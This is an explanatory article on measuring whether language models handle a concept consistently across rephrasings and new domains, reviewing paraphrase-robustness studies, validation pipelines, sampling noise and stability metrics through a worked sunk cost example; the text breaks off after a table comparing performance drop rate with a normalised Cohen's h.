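# Measuring whether a language model's grasp of a concept survives rephrasing and new domains, apart from its accuracy

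## What conceptual robustness is and why accuracy does not measure it

Conceptual robustness is how consistently a language model handles a concept when the wording, setting or task changes but the concept does not. Researchers usually grade language models by accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Accuracy does not measure robustness because a standard evaluation asks each question once, in one wording, and gives credit for a correct answer regardless of how the model reached it.

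The concept of sunk cost is a convenient example. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can get back, so it should not affect a decision about what to do next. Letting it affect the decision is the sunk cost fallacy. Here are five constructed questions about the concept.

| Form | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | A company has spent $8 million developing a product. Finishing it will cost $3 million more, and sales will then bring in $2 million in all. Should the company finish it? | No |
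| Rewording | A product will earn $2 million in all once it is ready, and getting it ready takes another $3 million. The firm behind it has already put in $8 million. Should the firm go on? | No |
| Medicine | A patient has got through five months of a six-month drug treatment with harsh side effects. New tests show that the last month cannot help her and that stopping now carries no risk. Should she finish the treatment? | No |
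| Definition | What is the sunk cost fallacy? | Going on with something because of what one has already put into it, when the costs and benefits still to come speak against going on |
| Writing a case | Write a short case in which someone commits the sunk cost fallacy. | Any case that fits the definition |

A model could answer the question correctly in its usual wording and fail any of the others. If it says "yes" to the reworded question, its answer depends on the wording, perhaps the order of the figures, since the figures themselves are the same. If it fails the medical question, it may have a rule that covers only budgets, or the familiar advice to complete a course of medicine may have overridden a broader rule. A model may also decide both business cases well but be unable to define the fallacy, just as many people use the grammar of their own language without being able to explain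 it. Asked for an example, a model might describe a manager who continues a project because expected sales exceed the remaining cost. That decision is sound, so the example has the setting of a sunk cost story but lacks the mistake that defines the fallacy.

We need some terms to tell these failures apart. A *concept* is a general rule or category that applies to many cases. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which tests 32 concepts including the sunk cost fallacy, contrasts a concept with a fact such as the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth, which gives no rule for other cases. An *item* is one underlying problem, whatever words express it, so the two questions about the $8 million product are a single item. The second question is a *rephrasing*, a different wording that asks for the same thing and has the same correct answer. An item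 and all its accepted rephrasings form a *variant set*. The patient's case is a different item, produced by a *domain shift*, which applies the same concept to a new subject with different facts.

*Consistency* is the degree to which a model's answers agree within a variant set, whether or not they are right. A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the test items without being the concept the test is meant to measure. The table allows one because all three yes-or-no questions have the answer "no", so a model that says "no" whenever a question mentions past spending answers all three correctly. If the expected sales rise from $2 million to $5 million, the company should finish the product, but the shortcut still gives "no".

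### Same answer, right answer, right rule

People who say that a model "has" a concept may mean that its answers stay the same, that they are right, or that the model uses the concept to produce them. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false.

A model that answers that the company should finish the product, however the question is worded, is consistent but wrong every time, because that answer commits the fallacy being tested. For another model, the usual wording may have appeared so often in the training text that the model repeats the answer that accompanied it. This second model is right on a test that uses only that wording, but its answer changes when the question is rephrased because it has no rule to apply.

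A model can also apply a concept correctly and still give answers that are wrong and change with rephrasing. Suppose the remaining cost comes as a list of twelve invoices. A model may set the $8 million aside, as it should, and compare the invoices with the expected sales, but add them up wrongly and get a different total when a rephrasing lists them in another order. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a similar documented case. Part of a model's network correctly distinguishes valid syllogisms from invalid ones, but other parts, which respond to how believable the premises are, outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises.

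A tester should worry most about a model whose answers are stable and correct on every test item but come from a shortcut. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The model classified them reliably, but it depended on actors' names that happened to correlate with good or bad reviews in the data. When the experimenters replaced a name with one that had the opposite association, the classification often flipped.

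Accuracy can stay the same even when rewording changes which items a model gets right, because gains and losses cancel in an average. For example, two models might each answer 100 items in an old and a new wording. The first answers 80 items correctly in both wordings and 20 incorrectly in both. The second answers 60 correctly in both, 20 correctly only in the old wording and 20 correctly only in the new. Both models score 80% on each wording, but rewording changes whether the second model is correct on 40 items and never does so for the first.

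Changes in individual answers also cancel out in the accuracy of real models. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave paraphrased questions to 13 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 and the open Llama and Qwen 3 families, all older than the frontier models of late 2026. The study turned off random sampling, so any change came from the wording. On the factual questions in TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% with its majority answer across all wordings. Accuracy differed by only 0.4 percentage points, but the grade differed on 16.5% of the questions. Across the whole study, that share reached 23%, and up to 47% of variant sets contained conflicting answers. Graders marked factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of the changes in grade were between a wrong answer and none at all.

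### Where the tests came from

Language processing researchers took the idea of testing whether an output stays the same from software engineering, where testers check what a program does without reading its code. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued that held-out test data often have the same biases as the training data, so accuracy on them overstates how well a model will do in use. Their method, CheckList, includes simple cases with known answers, changes that should shift the output in a known direction, and *invariance tests*, which make changes that should not affect the output. One invariance test swaps the place names in messages to airlines and checks that the model's sentiment prediction stays the same. This needs no answer key because the tester only compares two outputs of the same model.

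A version of the language model BERT was 91.1% accurate at telling whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates. But when Ribeiro and colleagues paired questions with paraphrases of them ("Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" with "Do you think I can gain weight from not eating enough?"), it failed to recognise them as duplicates 69% of the time.

A model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer both times. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) therefore scored agreement between wordings separately from correctness. It tested models on fill-in-the-blank sentences, using 328 sentence patterns for 38 factual relations. For example, one pattern asked for the network on which *Seinfeld* "originally aired", and another asked where it "premiered". A baseline that always gave the most common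 answer for the relation was 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate. BERT-large, the most consistent of the real models, gave the same answer for 61.1% of pairs of wordings. It was right 48.1% of the time on the standard wording, but right in every wording only 29.5% of the time. It also repeated some wrong answers, such as naming Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in three different wordings.

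Within each model, accuracy and consistency still correlated at 0.67 to 0.82, so it is unclear how far robustness simply follows accuracy. The tests also covered only single facts. A model can name the maker of Yahoo! Messenger however the question is worded without having a rule that it could apply to a new case.

Odouard and Mitchell (2022) argued in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* that understanding a concept requires the ability to use it in varied contexts, and that a test should therefore take one concept and vary its instances. Such a test checks whether a system that recognises one instance also recognises the others, which people tend to assume because a person would.

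They mainly used RAVEN, a set of picture puzzles in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid by choosing among eight answers. RAVEN was already known to allow shortcuts. Its makers had created the wrong answers by altering attributes of the right one, so the most common shape, size and shade among the choices pointed to the right answer. Networks trained on only the answer choices scored over 90%.

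Odouard and Mitchell wrote new puzzles by hand around two concepts, sameness and progression, and tested two systems that this flaw did not affect. The stronger system fell from 89% on the ordinary test to 62% on sameness and 68% on progression. The weaker one fell from 73% to 49% and 44%, respectively. The new puzzles were meant to be easy for people but had not yet been tested on them, so part of the drop may come from harder puzzles rather than a weak grasp of the concept. A successor, ConceptARC, addressed this by testing people too. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) describes it as having 480 tasks, 30 for each concept.

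### Reliability or understanding

All of these tests measure what a model does, and an old line of argument holds that no such test can show whether a model understands. In John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching symbols and writes replies that pass for a Chinese speaker's. Stevan Harnad (1990) compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the field "deeply divided" on whether a language model that draws the right inferences understands what it reads.

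Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reply that language models do not work this way, because they produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. But they still hold that performance is only defeasible evidence of competence. A model that succeeds on a benchmark but fails on trivial variations of it may have been right for the wrong reasons.

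The argument most relevant to testing is about whether to trust a model on a new case. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor deciding whether to believe a model's diagnosis of an unusual patient. The model could score 95% on a diagnostic benchmark while relying heavily on shortcuts. She could check its record on similar patients, but which patients count as similar depends on what causes the disease, which is what she is asking the model. They conclude that she needs to know what inside the model produces the answer. They define a model as understanding what it is doing in a given case when sound internal mechanisms, correctly applied to that case, control its output.

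Defenders of behavioural testing can accept that a single score doesn't show how it was achieved. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this with two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They propose more and better observation, changing the conditions systematically to see which strategy fits the pattern of behaviour. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) makes a direct case for paraphrase as evidence of meaning, arguing that a model that can competently reconstruct a meaning in many forms represents that meaning to some degree.

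Queloz and Beckmann themselves give a reason not to separate reliability from understanding too sharply. One established philosophical account treats understanding as a cluster of abilities. On that account, a doctor who asks whether a model's success extends to new cases and survives changes that preserve a problem's structure is already asking about understanding, and a robustness test measures part of it. But the test cannot fully establish understanding, because any finite list of questions fits more than one rule. The $5 million version of the sunk cost question eliminates the rule "say no when money has gone", but it does not eliminate other rules that agree with the concept on every question asked so far.

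Many of the findings published in this field are about reliability and hold on any view of understanding, such as the finding that a model changes its answer on a fifth of reworded items, or that its accuracy drops when the same concept moves to medicine. Claims that a model does or does not understand sunk cost, however, depend on which view is right. Cherep and colleagues, drawing on the study of animal behaviour, warn that failure to detect a capacity does not prove its absence. A model that fails the question about the patient may have a narrow rule that it applies dependably, or a general rule that does not reliably determine its answer. Queloz and Beckmann point out that these two cases look alike from outside but need different repairs. A model that never formed the general rule needs deeper pre-training, while one that formed it but fails to use it may need only further tuning.

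The same disagreement arises over models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding and regard it as an illusion, while Queloz and Beckmann see real but poorly coordinated understanding in the same answers. Behavioural tests can refute the claim that right answers come from the concept, using one well-chosen item on which the shortcut and the concept give different answers, but they can't confirm it alone. To confirm it, a researcher has to argue that no other plausible rule explains the answers, or look inside the model.

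## Writing rephrasings that keep the meaning

A variant set measures consistency only if every wording in it has the same right answer. Suppose the original $8 million question says that sales will bring in $2 million in total, but one rephrasing says $2 million a year. A model that switches from "no" to "yes" has probably interpreted both versions correctly, but it will be scored as inconsistent. A tester therefore has to prevent such changes of meaning and then check how many remain.

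### From one question to a variant set

The tester starts with an item whose answer is known and decides what will stay the same in every wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists the task, the content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the method of scoring. If one wording asks for "yes or no" and another asks for an explanation, the format may cause any difference in results. Scoring can also cause a difference. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of their apparent sensitivity to rigid answer matching. Such matching marks a correct answer wrong if it comes in unexpected words, such as "the firm should stop" instead of "no".

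Faghih and colleagues published a complete pipeline for rewriting questions, including the prompts. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini the original question, an instruction to keep its meaning, and a hint about what to vary. The hint may suggest a structural change, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive voice, or a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive.

The next step removes near copies. Overlap is the number of words that two texts share, divided by the number of words in the shorter one. A candidate stays only if its overlap is below 0.8. "How would you define the sunk cost fallacy?" shares four words with the six-word question "What is the sunk cost fallacy?", which gives 0.67, so it stays. "So what is the sunk cost fallacy?" shares all six, so it is removed. Because overlap ignores word order, this step also removes long rephrasings that only move clauses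 around.

GPT-4.1-mini then judges, yes or no, whether each remaining candidate is interchangeable with the original, with the same assumptions and the same answer. Next, a smaller model, a version of BART, runs an entailment check. It estimates how likely each text is to follow from the other, and the candidate must reach 0.75 in both directions. Checking only whether the original follows from the rephrasing would miss any details the rephrasing added.

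Five people then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs had exactly the same meaning. They agreed with the pipeline on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA and 96.9% from SimpleQA, both factual tests. Agreement was lower on the mathematics test MATH-500, at 94.6%, and lowest on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, at 92.4%, probably because word problems contain more figures and conditions that a rewording can lose.

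A script can catch paraphrases that are cut off or duplicated, because this takes no judgement about meaning. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) audited all 400 of its generated paraphrases and found few changes of meaning, but six broke off mid-sentence and eight questions had identical rewordings. A script can also compare the numbers in each original and its paraphrase, but a person has to read the mismatches it flags, since "a decade" and "10 years" are the same quantity.

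In Faghih and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-4.1-mini writes and judges the rephrasings and is also one of the 13 models tested, which could make it look more stable than it is. If it interprets two wordings differently, it is likely to reject the pair as a judge, so the pairs most likely to change its own answers are removed before it is tested, while those most likely to change another model's answers are not screened out this way. GPT-4.1-mini may also handle its own phrasing more consistently. It had the lowest rate of changed grades on GSM8K, by a narrow margin, but not on TruthfulQA, so the results don't settle whether this bias exists. Adding a second judge would not fix the problem, because it could only remove more rephrasings, not restore those GPT-4.1-mini rejected.

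It is safer to write and check rephrasings with models that are not under test, and to repeat the work with different models. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used one model to write rephrasings, another to validate them and a third to grade the answers. They then swapped these models and recalculated the share of problems that went from right to wrong under at least one rephrasing. Changing only the writer moved the average by 1.7 percentage points. Changing the validator and grader together lowered it from 45.9% to 36.2%, a drop larger than the margin of error of about four points on each figure. The fragility ranking of the eight tested models hardly changed. The choice of validator and grader can therefore affect estimates of how unstable a model is much more than it affects comparisons between models. Thakur and colleagues did not check their validator against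 human judgement.

### How close in meaning a rephrasing has to be

Faghih and colleagues require strict equivalence, so all wordings must have the same request and the same implications. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, use a looser standard, the *label-preserving* paraphrase. It must leave the correct answer unchanged, not contradict the rest of the problem, and fit the situation the problem describes, but it may add small pieces of information.

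In one problem used by Srikanth and colleagues, a man stands in front of a cashier at a grocery store, and the task is to decide whether the new sentence "The man got a discount" makes it more or less likely that he is smiling. They accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of the new sentence because it supports the same conclusion for the same reason. A two-way entailment check would reject it, since a discount need not be 10% or come from a coupon. They tried entailment models as a filter and found them too strict.

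The two standards also disagree about the sunk cost question, as these constructed candidates show.

| Candidate | Strictly equivalent? | Label-preserving? |
|---|---|---|
| Should a firm put $3 million more into a product that has already taken $8 million, if its sales will total $2 million? | Yes | Yes |
| A company has spent $8 million on a product. Finishing and selling it would lose another $1 million. Should it go ahead? | No | Yes |
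| A company has spent $8 million on a product. Another $3 million will finish it, and it will then earn $2 million a year. Should the company go on? | No | No |

The candidate rephrasing with the $1 million loss has the same answer as the original, but the model no longer has to do the subtraction. A model that fails the original and passes this version may have passed only because the item is easier.

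The looser standard allows more natural variety. To build the ParaNLU dataset, Srikanth and colleagues chose 1,000 reasoning problems of varied difficulty and had three crowdworkers per problem write three paraphrases each. The workers saw the whole problem, and as they typed, the screen showed how many words their version shared with the original. One of the researchers then checked every paraphrase in context, which left 7,782. On a sample of 100, four people agreed closely about which paraphrases were valid (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

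For comparison, Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,295 valid paraphrases from GPT-3 and a dedicated paraphrasing model. The paraphrases written by people differed more from the originals in both vocabulary and sentence structure. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was less consistent on the human paraphrases in three of the four groups of problems. They conclude that testing only on machine paraphrases can mislead. However, the people were given the whole problem and the models were given only the sentence to rewrite, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the paraphrases. The human paraphrases also differed more in meaning from the originals, so some of the extra inconsistency may be a response to new content.

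Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, also attribute a larger effect to paraphrases written by people. Llama 3 70B's scores changed most on a set of factual questions that people had paraphrased with the aim of varying the language. But even a trivial edit can change an answer. Llama 2 13B wrongly answered "yes" to "Is the derivative of a continuous function always continuous?" and correctly answered "no" when the question mark was missing.

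Strictly equivalent rephrasings are better for supporting a claim about stability under rewording because they leave fewer other explanations for a changed answer. Label-preserving paraphrases are closer to the range of ways people pose a problem. A tester who uses both kinds should score them separately.

### Which kind of rewording does the damage

A single score for a set of variants does not show whether a model failed on a synonym, a passive verb or a casual tone. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes by the level of language they affect: spelling and punctuation, word formation, sentence structure, meaning, links between sentences, and style or dialect. Further tests use old-fashioned words or unfamiliar names, or change the text's length. GPT-4o made about 100 altered texts for each kind of change in each task.

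The table gives the average change in score per text, in either direction, for some of these changes. In the pronoun task, the model identifies whom "he" or "she" refers to, and in the names task it finds the people, places and organisations in a sentence. The averages for these two tasks cover eight models, from BERT to GPT-5, and the mathematics average covers the five larger models.

| Change | Pronouns | Names | School mathematics |
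|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.5% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Capital letters | 7.6% | 11.5% | 2.2% |
| Active to passive | 26.2% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| Casual style | 15.8% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Singapore English | 15.8% | 8.5% | 3.0% |

How much a rephrasing hurts a model's performance depends heavily on the task. Passive verbs change who comes first in a sentence, which matters when a model has to match a pronoun to a person but has little effect on arithmetic. Changing capital letters matters most when the model has to find names, because names are usually capitalized. A tester studying sunk cost therefore cannot assume that the changes that hurt performance on other tasks will also hurt it on sunk cost questions, and should write several rephrasings of each kind.

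FLUKE also contains edits that are not rephrasings. Swapping the parties in "Bob sued Bill" changes the facts, and such swaps changed the right answer 82% of the time in the pronoun task. Otmakhova and colleagues update the answer key in these cases. Such items do not belong in a variant set, but they can reveal when a model repeats its old answer even though the question has changed.

Their annotators checked the altered texts for the classification tasks in two stages. They first decided whether each text was fluent and contained the intended change. If the change might affect the answer, they then did the task themselves on the altered text, without seeing the original answer, and could mark it as unclear. Without such checks, a type of rewording can look harmful only because more of its examples are bad. Annotators accepted 93% of the changes to a casual style but only half of those that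 altered a word's prefix or suffix. The authors checked the mathematics problems themselves and threw out one in which "blue birds" had become "sprat birds", because nobody could then tell how many blue birds there were.

GPT-4o both wrote the changes and took the tests, so Otmakhova and colleagues checked whether how well it produced each kind of change was related to how well it handled that kind. They found no clear relation. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-4o has an advantage over other models on sentences it wrote.

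### What a few faulty rephrasings do to the score

Suppose that 3% of the accepted rephrasings change the meaning and that each item has six rephrasings. If the faults occur independently, the probability that all six keep the meaning is 0.97⁶, or about 0.83, so about 17% of items have at least one faulty rephrasing. For 100 items, that means 18 faulty rephrasings out of 600, spread over about 17 items.

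A model that answers every wording correctly as written will still be marked wrong wherever a rephrasing changed the right answer, because the grader uses the original answer. At worst, this lowers average accuracy over the rephrasings by three points, but it lowers the share of items answered correctly in every wording by 17 points. GPT-4.1 gave conflicting answers in about 15% of the GSM8K variant sets of Faghih and colleagues, so a fault rate this low could in principle make a fully stable model look about that unstable.

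Larger sets are more likely to contain a faulty rephrasing. Thakur and colleagues had about 20 rewordings per problem, and at that size a 3% fault rate would affect 46% of sets if faults were independent. But faults may cluster in items that were ambiguous from the start. With six rephrasings per item, the same fault rate could affect as few as 3% of items, if all the faults fall in the same few items, or as many as 18%, if no item has more than one. Drift in meaning also counts most against the best models, because a model that already fails an item has no correct answer to lose.

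The most direct remedy is to have people read the cases in which the grade changed. In an example from Thakur and colleagues, a school problem gives the thicknesses of some books on a shelf, describes the others by comparison, and asks for the total. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved several rewordings, but when the problem was rewritten as a series of questions, it replied that it had too little information. The paper prints a shortened form of that version, which contains no measurements and asks how much thinner one book is than another, a fact the original states. Phi-4's reply was correct if the full version also lacks measurements.

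Auditors should not see the model's answers, and they should also read a random sample of sets in which the grades did not change. A model that overlooks "a year" and still answers "no" gets undeserved credit for consistency. Auditing only the sets with changed grades makes models look too stable, because it removes only the faults that made them look unstable.

Using several judge models can reduce the number of faults before the audit. When Faghih and colleagues accepted only GSM8K rephrasings that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 approved, agreement with people rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, reports agreement of 97 to 98% on pairs from three benchmarks. But judges can miss the same faults, and each extra judge may also reject sound but unusual rephrasings. With GPT-5.4-mini as the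 second judge, the average number of rephrasings per item fell from 8.4 to 4.4.

The tester should then recalculate the results on the audited or more strictly filtered subset and publish both versions. Faghih and colleagues did this with their stricter judges and report that their conclusions held. The general pattern did hold, but the effect varied between models. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the share of GSM8K questions on which the original wording and the majority of wordings got different grades stayed near 13% for GPT-3.5, but fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For these two stronger models, a third to a half of the measured instability disappeared with the doubtful rephrasings, though slightly smaller variant sets may explain part of the fall.

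### Running the same wording again

Even with perfect rephrasings, a model's answers can differ by chance, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Suppose a model answers "no" to the sunk cost question nine times out of ten, whatever the wording. Two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If the tester asks the question once in each of seven wordings, the chance of at least one disagreement is about 52%.

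Asking each wording several times under the same settings gives a baseline rate of disagreement, and only disagreement above that rate counts as sensitivity to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. Without the second figure, the first would look like gender bias. A test of paraphrases needs the same kind of control, which is the unchanged question asked again.

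In their later study, Faghih and colleagues measured this baseline for four models on three benchmarks, with seven wordings of each question and five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, two answers from the small open model Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. The wording therefore had an effect, but using a single run per wording would have overstated it by more than half. Answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1% of the questions right.

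A tester who cannot repeat every call can repeat a sample of them. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that rate a robot's progress from images and a written instruction. The main experiment made one call per instruction, and a check on 300 cases made ten calls per instruction. The ratings' standard deviation was 0.09 across repeated calls and 0.52 across paraphrases, so noise between calls explained little of the variation across paraphrases. Noise can explain far more in open-ended work. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026) found that repeated runs accounted for 34% of the variation in how much the models produced, and the prompts for only 4%. With only one run per wording, the result is at most an upper bound on the effect of wording, and *Brittlebench* (2026)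 presents its own estimate as an upper bound.

Many studies try to avoid the problem with deterministic decoding (also called greedy decoding or temperature 0), in which the model always picks the word it scores highest. This removes the random choice but does not guarantee the same output. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. That order can depend on which other requests the server is processing at the same moment. If two words have almost equal scores, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that even when the calculation is fully repeatable for a given batch of requests, results can still vary for the user, who does not control the batch.

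*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B received one prompt alone and then in a batch of eight identical copies. The two outputs first differed at the 58th token (a token is the unit of text a model produces at each step). Larger batches happened to match the original output, so the example shows only that batch size can change the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also found differences between types and numbers of graphics processors, and almost none when the calculations used higher numerical precision. Only testers who run the model themselves can choose that precision. In the later study by Faghih and colleagues, repeated greedy runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases, compared with up to 16.4% for different wordings. For a strong model that rarely changes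 its answer, a few per cent of variation between identical runs could be most of the measured effect of rephrasing.

Greedy decoding also hides how much a rewording changed the model's probabilities. The answer flips if the probability of "no" falls from 51% to 49%, but stays the same if it falls from 95% to 55%. Repeated sampling would show that the second change is much larger. It also reflects what users see if their application runs with some randomness.

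Testers can't choose the temperature for some models. Otmakhova and colleagues ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 1, their default, and the other models at 0. DeepSeek-R1's score on the names task changed by 13.0% on average, about twice as much as the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The researchers read this as a sign that reasoning models can be less robust, but without repeated runs of the unchanged texts, we can't tell how much of the gap is sampling noise.

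## Scoring how stable answers are across rephrasings

There are several ways to score how stable a model's answers are across the wordings in a variant set, and the results can differ widely. For the invented answers below, one common score is 20% and another is 80%. Each of the five items gives what a firm has already spent on a product, what finishing it will cost and what sales will bring in. The question is how much the firm will gain or lose from now on if it finishes. Answers are in millions of dollars, and a cross marks a wrong answer.

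| Item | Right answer | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Rewording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | −1 ✗ | +4 |
| C | −2 | −2 | −6 ✗ | −6 ✗ | −2 | −6 ✗ |
| D | +3 | −3 ✗ | +3 | +3 | −3 ✗ | +3 |
| E | +5 | −2 ✗ | −2 ✗ | +13 ✗ | −2 ✗ | +13 ✗ |

In item C, the firm has spent $4 million, needs another $5 million to finish and expects $3 million in sales, so finishing will lose it $2 million. The wrong answer, −6, comes from also subtracting the $4 million already spent, which is the sunk cost fallacy.

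Faghih and colleagues use all of the following scores, some of them under other names.

| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Items right in the original wording | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Mean accuracy | Right answers among all answers | 14 of 25 (56%) |
| Majority accuracy | Items whose most common answer is right | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Strict accuracy | Items right in every wording | 1 of 5 (20%) |
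| Accuracy on at least one wording | Items right in any wording | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Mismatch rate | Items whose original answer differs from the most common one | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Right-to-wrong flip rate | Items right at first whose most common answer is wrong | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Wrong-to-right flip rate | Items wrong at first whose most common answer is right | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Conflicting sets, by grade | Items with both right and wrong answers | 3 of 5 (60%) |
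| Conflicting sets, by answer | Items with at least two different answers | 4 of 5 (80%) |

Original accuracy leaves out the rephrasings. Majority accuracy includes them, but here it is also 60%, because item C went from right to wrong and item D from wrong to right. Mean accuracy doesn't show whether errors are spread over many items or concentrated in a few. Strict accuracy gives item B a zero for one error in five wordings, the same score as item E, which the model got wrong every time. Accuracy on at least one wording gives item C full credit, although the model committed the fallacy in three of the five wordings.

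The mismatch rate reflects the changes in C and D but not the one in B, where the original answer is also the most common one. The share of conflicting sets includes B, but it counts B's single differing answer as much as C's near-even split.

Flip rates show whether answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but each rate is calculated from only some of the items, sometimes very few. Faghih and colleagues report a wrong-to-right rate of 100% for Qwen 3 4B in reasoning mode on MATH-500, where the model had only one wrong answer to correct.

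"Flip rate" also has other meanings. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the share of questions on which any rephrasing changes the answer from the share of all rephrasings that do so. If one of four rephrasings changes the answer, as in item B, the question scores 100% on the first measure and 25% on the second. The paper also measures changes too small to alter the answer. It subtracts the log probability of "no" from that of "yes" and compares this margin between wordings. Of the two falls in probability compared earlier, the one from 95% to 55% changes the margin by 2.7, and the one from 51% to 49% changes it by 0.08.

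### Agreement of answers and agreement of grades

The model gave two different wrong answers to item E, so its answers conflict but its grades do not. A tester who compares only grades will miss this kind of instability.

Two different answers to the same problem can get the same grade only if both are wrong, so comparing grades instead of answers can miss most of the instability in a weak model. For Llama 3 8B on MATH-500, Faghih and colleagues found that two randomly chosen wordings of the same problem got different grades 11% of the time and different answers 45% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 3% and 5%.

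Answers can also agree because the model ignores part of the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma-27B had a flip rate of 9.4%, compared with 18.2% for the smaller MedGemma-4B. When the X-ray was replaced with a plain grey image, MedGemma-27B gave the same answer as before 85.0% of the time, and MedGemma-4B did so 66.4% of the time. Some of the larger model's stability may therefore come from answering without the image.

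### Measuring the size of the change

The simplest measure of change is the drop in accuracy from the original wording to the rephrasings. In the constructed table, accuracy falls from 0.60 to 0.55. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) used this measure on 599 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark, with one rephrasing of each. Accuracy fell by 0.06 to 0.10 for two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral had the largest drop, from 0.84 to 0.74 on the easier questions.

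Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have memorised some of the original questions. But a minority of the grade changes were from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by less than the share of questions whose grade changed. Faghih and colleagues also found many such gains, and point out that memorisation cannot explain them. Faulty rephrasings may also have caused some of the losses in the ARC study. Its automatic checks covered the length of each rephrasing and whether the text had changed, but not whether the meaning had stayed the same, and a manual inspection found that some rephrasings added or left out information.

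Another common score is the *performance drop rate*, which divides the drop in score after rephrasing by the original score. Ackerman and colleagues show that it treats gains and losses unequally. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a rate of 0.875, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7. When the original answer is wrong and any rephrasing is right, the rate is undefined because the original score is zero. Studies usually leave such items out, which removes gains and keeps losses.

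Ackerman and colleagues instead adapt Cohen's *h*, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions. If *o* is the score on the original wording and *p* is the share of rephrasings answered correctly, then

*h* = 2 arcsin(√*p*) − 2 arcsin(√*o*).

Dividing by π puts the result between −1 and 1. Losses are negative and gains are positive. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives −0.5, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives +0.5. The table shows both scores for the five constructed items.

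| Item | Original | Share of rephrasings right | Performance drop rate | Normalised *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.67 |
| D | 0 | 0.75 | undefined | +0.67 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

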